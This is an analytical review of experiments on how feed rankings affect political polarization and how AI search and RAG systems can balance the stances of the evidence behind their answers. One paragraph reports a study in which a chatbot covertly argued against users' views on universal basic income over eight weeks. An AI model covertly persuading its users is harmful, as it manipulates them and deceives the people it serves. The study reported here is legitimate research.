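Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree effect to about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because polarization has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year.

Polarization was one of ten main outcomes the researchers specified in advance. Two others also changed, with people reporting slightly worse experiences on the platforms and spending a different amount of time there. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Testing ten outcomes increases the risk that one of them looks significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, but the published estimate and margin of error imply a value of about 0.02 for polarization. The result for worse experiences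 would meet that threshold. The fall in polarization is therefore plausible but uncertain, so it matters whether other experiments found something similar.

Daily use changed little in minutes, but the percentage changes were not trivial. Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X, where participants had averaged only about three minutes a day. Across the three platforms, use fell by about 2%, which could be due to chance. This evidence suggests that a platform can make its ranking less divisive without losing much of its audience.

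X may also account for much of the effect on polarization. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before the changes began, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This group was only about half of the sample, so the estimate may be smaller by chance.

### Adding news from across the spectrum

Add News is the ranking closest to the methods for diversifying viewpoints. Its designers selected 95 outlets that the rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both consider highly reliable. They aimed for a pool of posts with 25% from left-leaning outlets, 50% from moderate ones and 25% from right-leaning ones. News could make up at most 15% of anyone's daily posts.

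To choose posts for each person, the system took 50 posts at random from that person's recent feed. For each one, it found the five news posts with the most similar embeddings. It counted how often each news post came up, then queued the 50 with the highest counts in random order.

This last step works against the target mix because it selects by similarity alone. The designers relied on the variety of the pool to keep the result balanced. Suppose someone's feed is full of complaints about the cost of tariffs. The most similar news posts will also be about costs and may come mainly from outlets on one side, even though a quarter of the pool is right-leaning. Stray and colleagues report how many posts Add News inserted but not the political mix each person received, so how much political spread it delivered is unknown.

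With Add News, polarization fell by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest fall of the five interventions. But Add News was meant to increase knowledge of the news, and its estimated effect on knowledge was slightly negative (−0.089) and not significant. The margin of error makes a gain of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. The test may have been too coarse to detect learning, since people judged only five headlines as true or false in each survey. The headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which many participants would have heard about anyway.

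The fall in polarization can't be credited to political spread, because Add News changed several things at once. It increased the amount of news in the feed, raised the average credibility of the sources and pushed other posts further down. An article about a hurricane from a reliable, centrist outlet might reduce hostility simply by replacing an insulting post. To isolate the effect of spread, researchers would need to show another group the same amount of equally credible news from a politically narrower range of outlets.

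Participants also reported worse experiences, with a decline of 0.068 standard deviations, more than under any other ranking. The index covers whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is upsetting, and that added posts may take the place of posts people value more. The second explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better, because Add News didn't remove anything. In the Swiss news-app trial, readers found varied lists as useful as others, but they had opened the app to read news, and people who open Facebook to see their friends' posts may be less pleased to find Associated Press stories.

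### Posts that both sides value

Diverse Approval uses bridging-based ranking, which differs from viewpoint diversity despite the similar name. A bridging system favours items that people who usually disagree would both approve of. X's Community Notes, which adds context written by users to misleading posts, works this way.

In Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale from 1 to 5. The post's bridging score is the lower of the two:

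$$b = \min(s_R,\ s_D)$$

A post needed a score of at least 3 to qualify. With invented scores, four posts about the tariffs show how this differs from diversification:

| Post | Republicans | Democrats | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conservative newspaper's editorial against the tariffs | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A report on what the tariffs cost carmakers | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A union leader's attack on the tariffs as a tax on the poor | 2 | 5 | 2 |
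| A speech defending the tariffs as pressure against drug smuggling | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the editorial and the report qualify, and neither defends the tariffs. A system that diversified by stance would include the speech because it differs from the other posts. Bridging scores each post separately, so all the posts in a feed can score high and still take the same position. Conversely, a feed with five posts that only Democrats like and five that only Republicans like has plenty of political spread but no bridging posts.

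Bridging may suit a platform that wants to reduce hostility, since posts that appeal to both sides are less likely to insult either. It is less suited to showing people the strongest arguments against their own position. It also depends on how well a language model simulates an average Republican or Democrat, and the designers didn't systematically check the model's scores.

Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization and was the only ranking that reduced time on X, by about half a minute a day. The difference between the effects of adding varied news and bridging on polarization is small enough to be due to chance, so these results don't show that adding varied news works better.

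### Fewer posts from one's own side

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Meta changed whose posts consenting American users saw for three months around the 2020 election. The final sample was 23,377 people, including a control group. A classifier estimated each user's political leaning and gave pages and groups the average leaning of their audiences. In the treatment group's feeds, Meta then ranked everything from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own side lower, whether or not it was about politics.

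| Source | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Content from the other side replaced less than half of the lost like-minded content. Sources with no clear leaning supplied most of the rest, because a feed built mainly from a person's friends and chosen pages contains little from political opponents. Re-ranking search results is likewise limited by how much opposing content is available to rank.

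The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, positions on issues and belief in false claims about the election. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. That limit doesn't exclude an effect of 0.027, the size Stray and colleagues found. But the sample was large enough to detect a change of about 0.02 in affective polarization, so an effect of 0.027 on that measure would probably have shown up.

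### Following the other side

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) came closer to testing the political leaning of news by itself. Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed which news sites people visited. People who saw more news from the opposing side became less negative about the opposing party, but their political opinions didn't detectably change. Stray and colleagues put the effect on polarization at 0.96 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations.

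Facebook's ranking weakened the treatment, because the algorithm showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet they had subscribed to than it would have shown from a like-minded one. In an account by the American Economic Association, Levy stressed that the experiment had only nudged people: "I didn't force anyone to read anything." The results therefore apply best to people who will accept an offer to subscribe.

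An earlier Twitter experiment, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), raised the worry that seeing opposing views might make polarization worse. The researchers offered Democrats and Republicans $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers paid them extra for correctly answering questions about the messages and for naming an animal whose picture the account had posted.

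Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but this could be due to chance. The paper also gives an estimate of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every question about the messages, but this is probably too high. Only 53 people met this standard, and the method attributes the whole group's change to them, although many others also followed the account and may have reacted to it.

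The backfire effect that Bail and colleagues found doesn't seem to be general. Levy found no change in opinions among people who saw news from opposing outlets, and Nyhan and colleagues found no hardening of opinions when like-minded posts became less common. The source of the content may explain the difference. Bail and colleagues exposed people largely to prominent partisans, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and they suggest that hostility to elites could have contributed. Recommending opposing politicians to vary viewpoints is probably riskier than recommending opposing newspapers.

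### One more opposing video

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted system offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. People could watch up to five videos, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

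The slanted system raised the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points, which is what random clicking would produce. It raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by only 6 points. Attitudes hardly changed. In one of the three experiments, views shifted by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 among one group of moderates. Almost every other effect on attitudes was indistinguishable from zero.

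The first video influenced people's policy views more than the recommendations did. The researchers assigned moderates to start with either a liberal or a conservative video, and this shifted their views by two or three times the smallest recommendation effect the experiments could reliably detect. The videos could therefore persuade people, but changing one recommendation in four altered what they watched too little, or too briefly, to change their views much.

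### Removing hostility instead of one side

The clearest effect on feelings came from an experiment that did not take political balance into account. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score political posts on X for eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, social distrust and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as polarizing if it showed at least four of the eight signs. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

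After three days without changes, one group of participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, which cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees. In a parallel experiment, participants saw 23% more polarizing posts than a control group, and their warmth fell by 2.5 degrees. Both margins of error come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction. The two experiments had 1,256 participants in total, far fewer than the one on Facebook.

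About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the researchers found no significant change in how long people spent on the site or how often they reposted. In answers to questions placed within the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer polarizing posts. Those differences had disappeared by the final survey, a day after the experiment ended.

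Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees is not directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, although Stray and colleagues describe the two as similar. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. If half of that change came from feelings towards the other party, as in the wider index, the comparable figure is about 0.7 degrees. Six months of the five rankings may therefore have changed feelings towards opponents about a third as much as a week without hostile posts did.

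### Why exposure can change more than attitudes

| Experiment | What changed in people's exposure | What changed in their attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less content from like-minded sources | Nothing detectable |
| Levy | More news from the outlets offered | About 1 degree less polarization, no change in opinions |
| Bail and colleagues | 24 messages a day from the other side | Republicans slightly more conservative |
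| Liu and colleagues | Three recommendations in four from one side, instead of two | Almost nothing |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer polarizing posts | 2.1 degrees more warmth towards the other party |
| Add News | Up to 15% of posts from credible news outlets | 0.044 standard deviations less polarization |

A large change in a feed can have little effect on how much political content someone reads. In the Facebook experiment, the control group saw an average of 267 items a day, about 55 of them from opposing sources. The treatment group saw 255, about 71 of them from opposing sources. Politics accounts for only about 7% of what a typical American sees on Facebook. At that rate, the treatment added roughly one political item a day from the other side. The other 15 could have been personal posts, such as birthday photos, from people with opposing politics.

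Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also saw little added news. They used the three platforms on their computers for about eight and a half minutes a day. If they gave every post equal time, they saw at most about 75 seconds of added news a day. Most people also get political information from television, friends and other websites, which the experiments didn't change.

Users' own choices partly undid the changes. Facebook users who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones that remained, and less likely to react to each opposing post they saw. Similarly, in Google searches, strong partisans differed more in what they clicked than in the results they saw. Even people who read an opposing argument rarely change their minds about a party they have supported for years, especially in the last weeks of an election campaign.

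These reasons apply to every experiment here, so they don't explain why removing hostile posts affected feelings more than changing whose posts people saw. The difference may lie in how much hostile content each treatment removed. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook lowered the share of uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81%. On X, the treatment removed almost all polarizing posts from feeds in which one post in nine had been polarizing. If hostility makes people dislike their opponents, a system can greatly change the balance of left and right without removing most of what causes the dislike. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic fits this explanation, as does Bail and colleagues' result if messages from partisan elites are often hostile.

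The experiments are hard to compare directly because they also differed in platform, year and length. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics, which would have made an effect easier to find. Levy's result is also a reason not to dismiss political spread. News from the other side slightly softened feelings about people, though not positions on issues, without anyone filtering out hostile posts. These experiments therefore give little support to the hope that varying viewpoints will bring opinions closer together.

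### Would a permanent change do more?

The treatments lasted from 23 minutes to several months, while political identities form over decades. A longer treatment might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Stray and colleagues argue that their final survey probably captured the lasting effect, because users adapt to a new ranking within about three months. Across these experiments, effects did not appear to grow with duration, though the treatments differ too much for a proper comparison. The case for longer experiments is strongest for young people and new users, whose views may be less settled.

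The browser extensions in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the X experiment worked only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants in the Challenge could still have seen their usual feeds there. The measured effects were therefore probably smaller than they would have been if the feeds had changed on every device. This can't explain the lack of an effect on Facebook, because Meta changed the ranking itself, without an extension.

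Network effects are harder to judge. If everyone's feed changed, people who became less hostile might post fewer hostile things, which would affect their friends. Politicians and publishers might also write differently if outrage no longer gained them an audience. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people can't detect either process. Stray and colleagues expect both to increase the effect, which is reasonable but untested. People could also learn which phrases a classifier counts as compassionate and add them to otherwise unchanged attacks.

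The sample may not be typical either. The researchers had to contact more than 250,000 people to recruit it, and participants had to be willing to keep a research extension on their computers. Fewer than 4,000 of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so dropout shouldn't have created a false effect, but people with less patience for changes to their feeds could react differently.

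Even a true effect of only a degree or two could be worthwhile. According to Stray and colleagues, a review of other attempts to reduce partisan hostility found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, but most were single sessions that would be difficult to repeat for millions of people and whose effects may not last. A ranking can run indefinitely at little cost per user. This comparison assumes the small effect is real, and a result with a p-value of about 0.02 among ten outcomes needs to be replicated before a platform relies on it.

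### Should a platform try to change attitudes?

Many people would not want a company to have the power to change how citizens feel about political parties by adjusting its feed. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part, but ordinary users wouldn't have, and most people in the X experiment didn't notice any difference. Piccardi and colleagues demonstrated that changing a feed can make people 2 degrees colder towards their opponents as well as 2 degrees warmer, so a company could presumably do either without telling users.

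The usual reply to the claim that platforms should do nothing is that no ranking is neutral. A feed that selects for clicks and comments may already be affecting attitudes, so leaving it alone is also a choice. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify any particular goal. Stray and colleagues say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it or produce consensus. Their index fits this aim imperfectly because it counts people as less polarized if they come to think less of their own party, even if they feel no better about the other one. About half of the measured change was of this kind.

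Defining harmful content also involves political judgements. Few people would object to moving threats down a feed, but one of the eight signs that Piccardi and colleagues used is opposition to compromise with the other party, a legitimate position that people in both parties hold. Requiring four of the eight signs protects most posts that merely express this position. A platform that lowered the threshold would start to hide ordinary political arguments.

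The objection is weaker for diversification, because a platform can offer varied news without trying to change anyone's feelings. It could justify Add News as a way to inform people, as a newspaper does when it prints columnists who disagree. The test is then whether people learn more or value what they get, and Add News failed on both counts. Its only measured benefit was a change in attitudes, which this justification was meant to avoid relying on.

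Letting users choose their ranking would answer much of the objection about consent but, like the λ slider, it might reach few of the people it is meant for. A platform that makes a calmer ranking the default should at least announce the change, publish the criteria and let people turn it off. Under those conditions, penalizing threats and insults from all sides seems easier to defend than adjusting the balance of parties in each person's feed, and there is somewhat better evidence that it reduces hostility.

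## Balanced evidence for AI-written answers

People choose what to open from a social media feed or a page of search results, but AI search products such as ChatGPT Search and Google's AI Overviews do much of the reading for them. These products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents retrieved for the question. Someone who asks whether the US should put tariffs on Canada and Mexico might get a single paragraph written from five documents.

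Each document matters more in a RAG system that retrieves only five, because swapping one changes a fifth of the model's evidence, while swapping one article in a list of ten changes a tenth of the list, and many readers never scroll down to it. The user may never see the model's evidence. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite a Pew analysis in which Americans clicked on an ordinary Google result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Some of that gap may exist because Google adds summaries to questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Aral and colleagues also ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share that produced an AI Overview in the United States rose from 42% to 67%.

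### Finding every side of a question

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduced an early test of whether retrieval finds every side of a question. Its benchmark, BERDS, has about 3,200 questions from opinion surveys and debate collections, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Most have one perspective for and one against. A language model checks which perspectives each document contains, and a list of five documents passes only if it covers all of the question's perspectives.

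The best retrieval system passed the test on about 40% of the questions. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 documents from several systems, the pool covered every perspective for 89% of the questions. The missing documents were therefore usually in the web collection but ranked too low.

Chen and Choi tried two remedies in eight combinations of retrieval system and collection. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which penalizes similarity to documents already chosen, improved coverage in four of them. Query expansion improved it in six. In this method, GPT-4 wrote several perspectives on the question, and the system searched for each one and took the top documents from each search in turn. In the strongest combination, each remedy raised the pass rate from 31% to about 34%.

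Query expansion may have worked because retrieval systems favour documents that agree with the query. When a list covered only one side, it was usually the supporting side, and rewriting the question as a statement for one side moved the results towards that side. This tendency could contribute to the narrow-search effect that Leung and Urminsky found with Google.

Newer retrieval models may well do better, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The pass mark also allows uneven proportions, so a set of four articles against the tariffs and one in favour would pass.

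### Opinions as well as facts

The right proportions depend partly on the question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) contrast asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. More evidence should narrow the first question to one answer, but for the second it should show more accurately how the owners disagree. Reducing their opinions to a single view loses information. Of the 36 RAG benchmarks the researchers surveyed, only one tests how well a system summarises a range of opinions.

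They propose that a system should minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = W(P_{pop}, P_{ret}) + \alpha\, W(P_{pop}, P_{reader}) + \beta \max_{g} \Delta_g$$

P<sub>pop</sub> is the distribution of opinion in the population, P<sub>ret</sub> is the distribution in the retrieved documents, and P<sub>reader</sub> is the distribution a reader would infer from the answer. W is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which Earl and colleagues used to compare recommendations with a reader's history. Δ<sub>g</sub> measures how badly the documents represent group g, so the last term depends on the worst-represented group. The weights α and β set the importance of the second and third terms. Evaluating the formula for every query would take too much computation, so it describes a goal rather than a working algorithm.

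Agrawal and colleagues built O-RAG. Before indexing a collection, it uses a language model to label the opinions in each document, including their sentiment and strength, and to record details about the author. In tests on hotel reviews and a forum for online sellers, the labels brought the sentiment of the retrieved documents 18% to 48% closer to that of the whole collection. Human raters preferred O-RAG's answers in 79% of comparisons on the forum data. But the retrieved forum posts came from a narrower range of sellers, covering 68% of business-size categories compared with 78% without the labels.

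Agrawal and colleagues estimate the population's opinions from the collection itself, but people who write about tariffs online, for example, are unlikely to be typical of the public. This weakness would matter more in politics, which none of these tests involved.

### Varied documents, similar answers

Even a well-chosen set of documents may not produce a varied answer. In *DIVERGE*, Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) had four language models answer 200 open-ended questions ten times each. Half of the questions came from a benchmark on political and social issues. The models generally gave less varied answers with ordinary RAG than without any documents. Re-ranking with MMR or searching with several versions of the question made little difference, because the models kept returning to the same few points.

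DIVERGE, the researchers' own system, therefore changes the writing as well as the retrieval:

1. It writes an ordinary RAG answer and summarises the viewpoint.
2. The model reviews the viewpoints covered so far and names one that is missing.
3. It writes a search query for that viewpoint and retrieves documents from the web.
4. It re-ranks them by relevance to the new query, with penalties for similarity to documents from earlier rounds and to those already chosen in this round.
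5. It writes an answer from the new viewpoint, then revises it to make sure it addresses the original question.
6. It returns to the second step until it has enough answers.

If the first answer about tariffs dealt with car prices, the next query might be about using tariffs as pressure against drug smuggling.

DIVERGE's answers were about twice as varied as those the models gave without documents, and quality, as judged by a language model, fell by less than 2% on average. The researchers also combined variety and quality into one score from 0 to 1. With GPT-5-mini on the political questions, ordinary RAG scored 0.12, RAG with MMR 0.16 and DIVERGE 0.66.

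These scores measure variety across ten answers to the same question, but most people ask once and read one answer. Ten people could each get a different one-sided answer about tariffs, and DIVERGE would still score well. The method suits someone who wants to explore several positions. Someone who reads only one answer to a political question needs that answer to include the competing positions.

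### Two for, two against and one neutral

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tried to balance the evidence for AI-written answers by controlling the stance of the documents behind each one. They used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, including over-the-counter birth control and electronic voting machines. Accurate but one-sided documents skewed one version of the collection towards supporting answers and another towards opposing ones. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this skew, and copying the collection's mix of opinions would reproduce it.

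The correction is a fixed quota:

1. The system retrieves 50 documents and ranks them by relevance.
2. A small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral.
3. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
4. If it can't find enough of one kind, it looks for more among ranks 21 to 50. If it still has fewer than five documents, it fills the remaining places by rank, whatever their stance.

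The full method also uses a debiasing prompt to warn the model that the documents may be unbalanced and instruct it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

A separate language model labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the stance score is the average. A score of +0.373 means that the share of supporting answers was about 37 percentage points higher than the share of opposing ones. Under the heaviest skew, the scores were:

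| How the system chose five documents | Collection skewed towards support | Collection skewed towards opposition |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (the top five) | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Random choice | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Marginal relevance | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota with debiasing prompt | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota clearly did better than random choice whether the collection leaned towards opposition or support, but it clearly did better than marginal relevance only when the collection leaned towards opposition. In that case, the two methods' scores differed by 0.187 (95% confidence interval 0.071 to 0.311). When the collection leaned towards support, they differed by 0.043, and the interval included zero. The comparison also slightly favours the quota, which could draw on the top 50 results, while marginal relevance was limited to the top 20. Yang and colleagues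 tested marginal relevance only with λ at 0.5.

The quota had a larger effect than the prompt. With the prompt alone, the scores were +0.256 and −0.291, probably because an instruction to weigh both sides can't supply arguments that the documents lack. Marginal relevance was tested without the prompt, so comparing it with the last row of the table isn't fair.

The full method also worked with four other language models. Their scores ranged from −0.424 to +0.495 without correction and from −0.034 to +0.063 with it.

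### Why different wording need not mean a different stance

Marginal relevance selected slightly fewer of the documents responsible for the skew than the quota did. In the collection skewed towards opposition, it selected an average of 0.90 of them per question, compared with 0.99 for the quota, yet its answers leaned further towards opposition. Leaving out one of these documents does little to balance the answers if its replacement supports the same side.

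A penalty on similar text doesn't prevent this, because articles can oppose the tariffs in different words. "Tariffs will protect American jobs" and "tariffs will not protect American jobs" differ by only one word, so an embedding model may place them close together, and MMR could then drop one as a near-duplicate. Agrawal and colleagues also raise this objection.

Documents can look dissimilar and still contain much the same information, as Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search for Coverage*. They trained a retrieval model, CoveR, to favour documents that answer many sub-questions of a query, and it covered about 10% more of the relevant facts than strong alternatives. CoveR reduces repetition but doesn't control stance, since a document could answer every sub-question about tariffs from one side's point of view.

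### Errors, cost and answer quality

The quota depends on correct stance labels. On topics that were not in its training data, Yang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no errors. It was very good at recognising neutral documents, so most of its mistakes were between support and opposition, the kind that damages a quota most. Under the heaviest skew, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label for 30% of questions in the support-leaning collection and 23% in the other. With the full method, the average stance for these questions was still close to zero, though the margins of error were wide.

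One failure involved a question about electronic voting machines. Two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier wrongly labelled them as opposing the machines because of their hostile tone. The model therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral document and no opposing ones. An article supporting tariffs could cause the same error if most of its text attacks free-trade agreements. Full newspaper articles may also be harder to label than the debate texts in this experiment, which had a median length of 66 words.

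In 10 of 420 cases, the system found no neutral document in the top 50, so it gave the fifth place to a document from one side.

The quota adds little processing time. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the language model took to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took 954 milliseconds, or about 16%. The method makes no extra calls to the language model.

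It also didn't seem to make answers worse. Yang and colleagues compared answers with and without the full method on a collection that nobody had skewed. On a five-point scale, a language model's average rating for coverage of the arguments rose from 4.00 to 4.51 with the method, and for relevance from 4.72 to 4.88. Accuracy and support from the sources hardly changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also gave the balanced ones higher average scores, but they agreed on which answer was better only 60% of the time.

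### Which sources AI search products cite

Nobody outside the companies can test commercial products this closely, so auditors mostly study the sources those products cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed about 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models, collected between March and May 2025, of which 9% went to news outlets. Like Robertson and colleagues' Google study, the audit scored outlets by which party's supporters shared them on Twitter. Right-leaning outlets received 0.3% to 1.2% of each company's news citations, while left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to about 25%.

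The paper calls this a pronounced liberal bias, but most of the citations went to outlets it classed as centrist. These included the New York Times and CNN, so a narrower definition of the centre would have made the lean look larger. Most of the users' questions were not about politics, and the audit didn't compare the citations with ordinary search results for the same questions.

Aral and colleagues made that comparison for Google. AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than the ordinary results did. They also cited more low-credibility sources, and their text was less varied. Both audits can be right, because a product's citations can lean left overall but less than the ordinary results do.

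The direction of the lean also varies by country. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that the news outlets cited by a public AI service in Iceland had audiences somewhat to the right of the population. In 287 answers, the service never cited the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source. The sample is small, with 153 citations of outlets whose audiences the researchers could place politically. The count also doesn't explain RÚV's absence, which could come from the ranking or from technical limits on what the service can read.

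These audits describe only the sources an answer cites. A model can cite a left-leaning newspaper for the date a tariff took effect, or cite outlets from both sides but use only one side's arguments. Auditors would also need to check the stance of each answer.

Users seem unlikely to push companies towards more balanced sources. In 1,534 comparisons between two AI answers, Yang found that people tended to choose the longer one, and found no significant link between their choice and the political leaning of the cited news outlets.

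### What one-sided answers do to users

A one-sided summary can change opinions, at least briefly. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search pages on four debated health topics to 2,004 people. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, and others had no summary. Each kind of summary moved attitudes in the direction it stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed support for related policies.

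The effect may be much smaller when people use AI for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36. The effect was limited mainly by how often the subject came up, since 40% of the people with the slanted chatbot never had a conversation that touched on basic income.

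That limit offers less protection in search, because someone who asks about tariffs has already raised the subject. An answer written from one-sided documents might therefore influence people more than a passing remark from a chatbot, though probably less than a conversation designed to persuade. Neither experiment tested slanted retrieval directly.

AI search may also change what people ask. In two experiments, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (*Generative Echo Chamber?*, 2024) found that people asked questions that leaned more towards their existing views when they used an AI search system than when they used ordinary web search, even when the AI was neutral. An AI that agreed with them increased polarization, while one that disagreed did little to reduce it. Balancing the evidence for each question might therefore not be enough if the follow-up questions all favour one side.

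Balanced answers don't seem to drive many people away. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 political issues without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
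| GPT, written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People's approval was less than 10% lower, on average, when they got the balanced answer instead of one from their own side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for opponents of legal abortion. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's pleased both about equally.

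### When zero is the wrong goal

An average stance of zero doesn't mean any single answer is balanced. If 105 of 210 answers argue only for a policy and the other 105 only against one, the score is 0, the same as for 210 answers that present both sides. Yang and colleagues' full method probably did better than this, since it gives the model documents from both sides each time, but we can't confirm that from the average. The share of answers that fairly present each position would be a better measure.

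Zero is also the wrong target for many questions. A student who asks for the strongest case for tariffs should get a one-sided answer. Someone who asks what Americans think about tariffs needs to know how many people hold each view, which a fixed quota can't show. On settled facts, the false-balance objection applies to the quota. Even on policy questions, the evidence about likely effects can favor one side, and answers that always ended in the middle would hide this.

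Stray and colleagues propose a different standard for disputes about values. They first rule out any answer that could be improved for one side without losing approval from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one that both sides approve of most equally. A refusal to answer has a stance of zero but would usually fail this standard, because people on both sides would prefer something more useful. The answer with a paragraph for each side came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues.

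Approval is also an imperfect goal, because two sides can approve of an answer that is vague or wrong, and some people object to presenting the other side at all. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the subject did not have two sides. Stray and colleagues limited their test to questions about values, which avoids the worst cases.

A fixed quota therefore seems most useful as a default for policy disputes, applied after the system has identified the type of question. The system should drop the quota when the user asks for one side. Because few users will check the sources, the answer needs to show where the disagreement lies and how strong the evidence is. Aral and colleagues suggest marking contested claims in AI summaries, which would at least alert readers to disputes that a fluent paragraph can easily hide.
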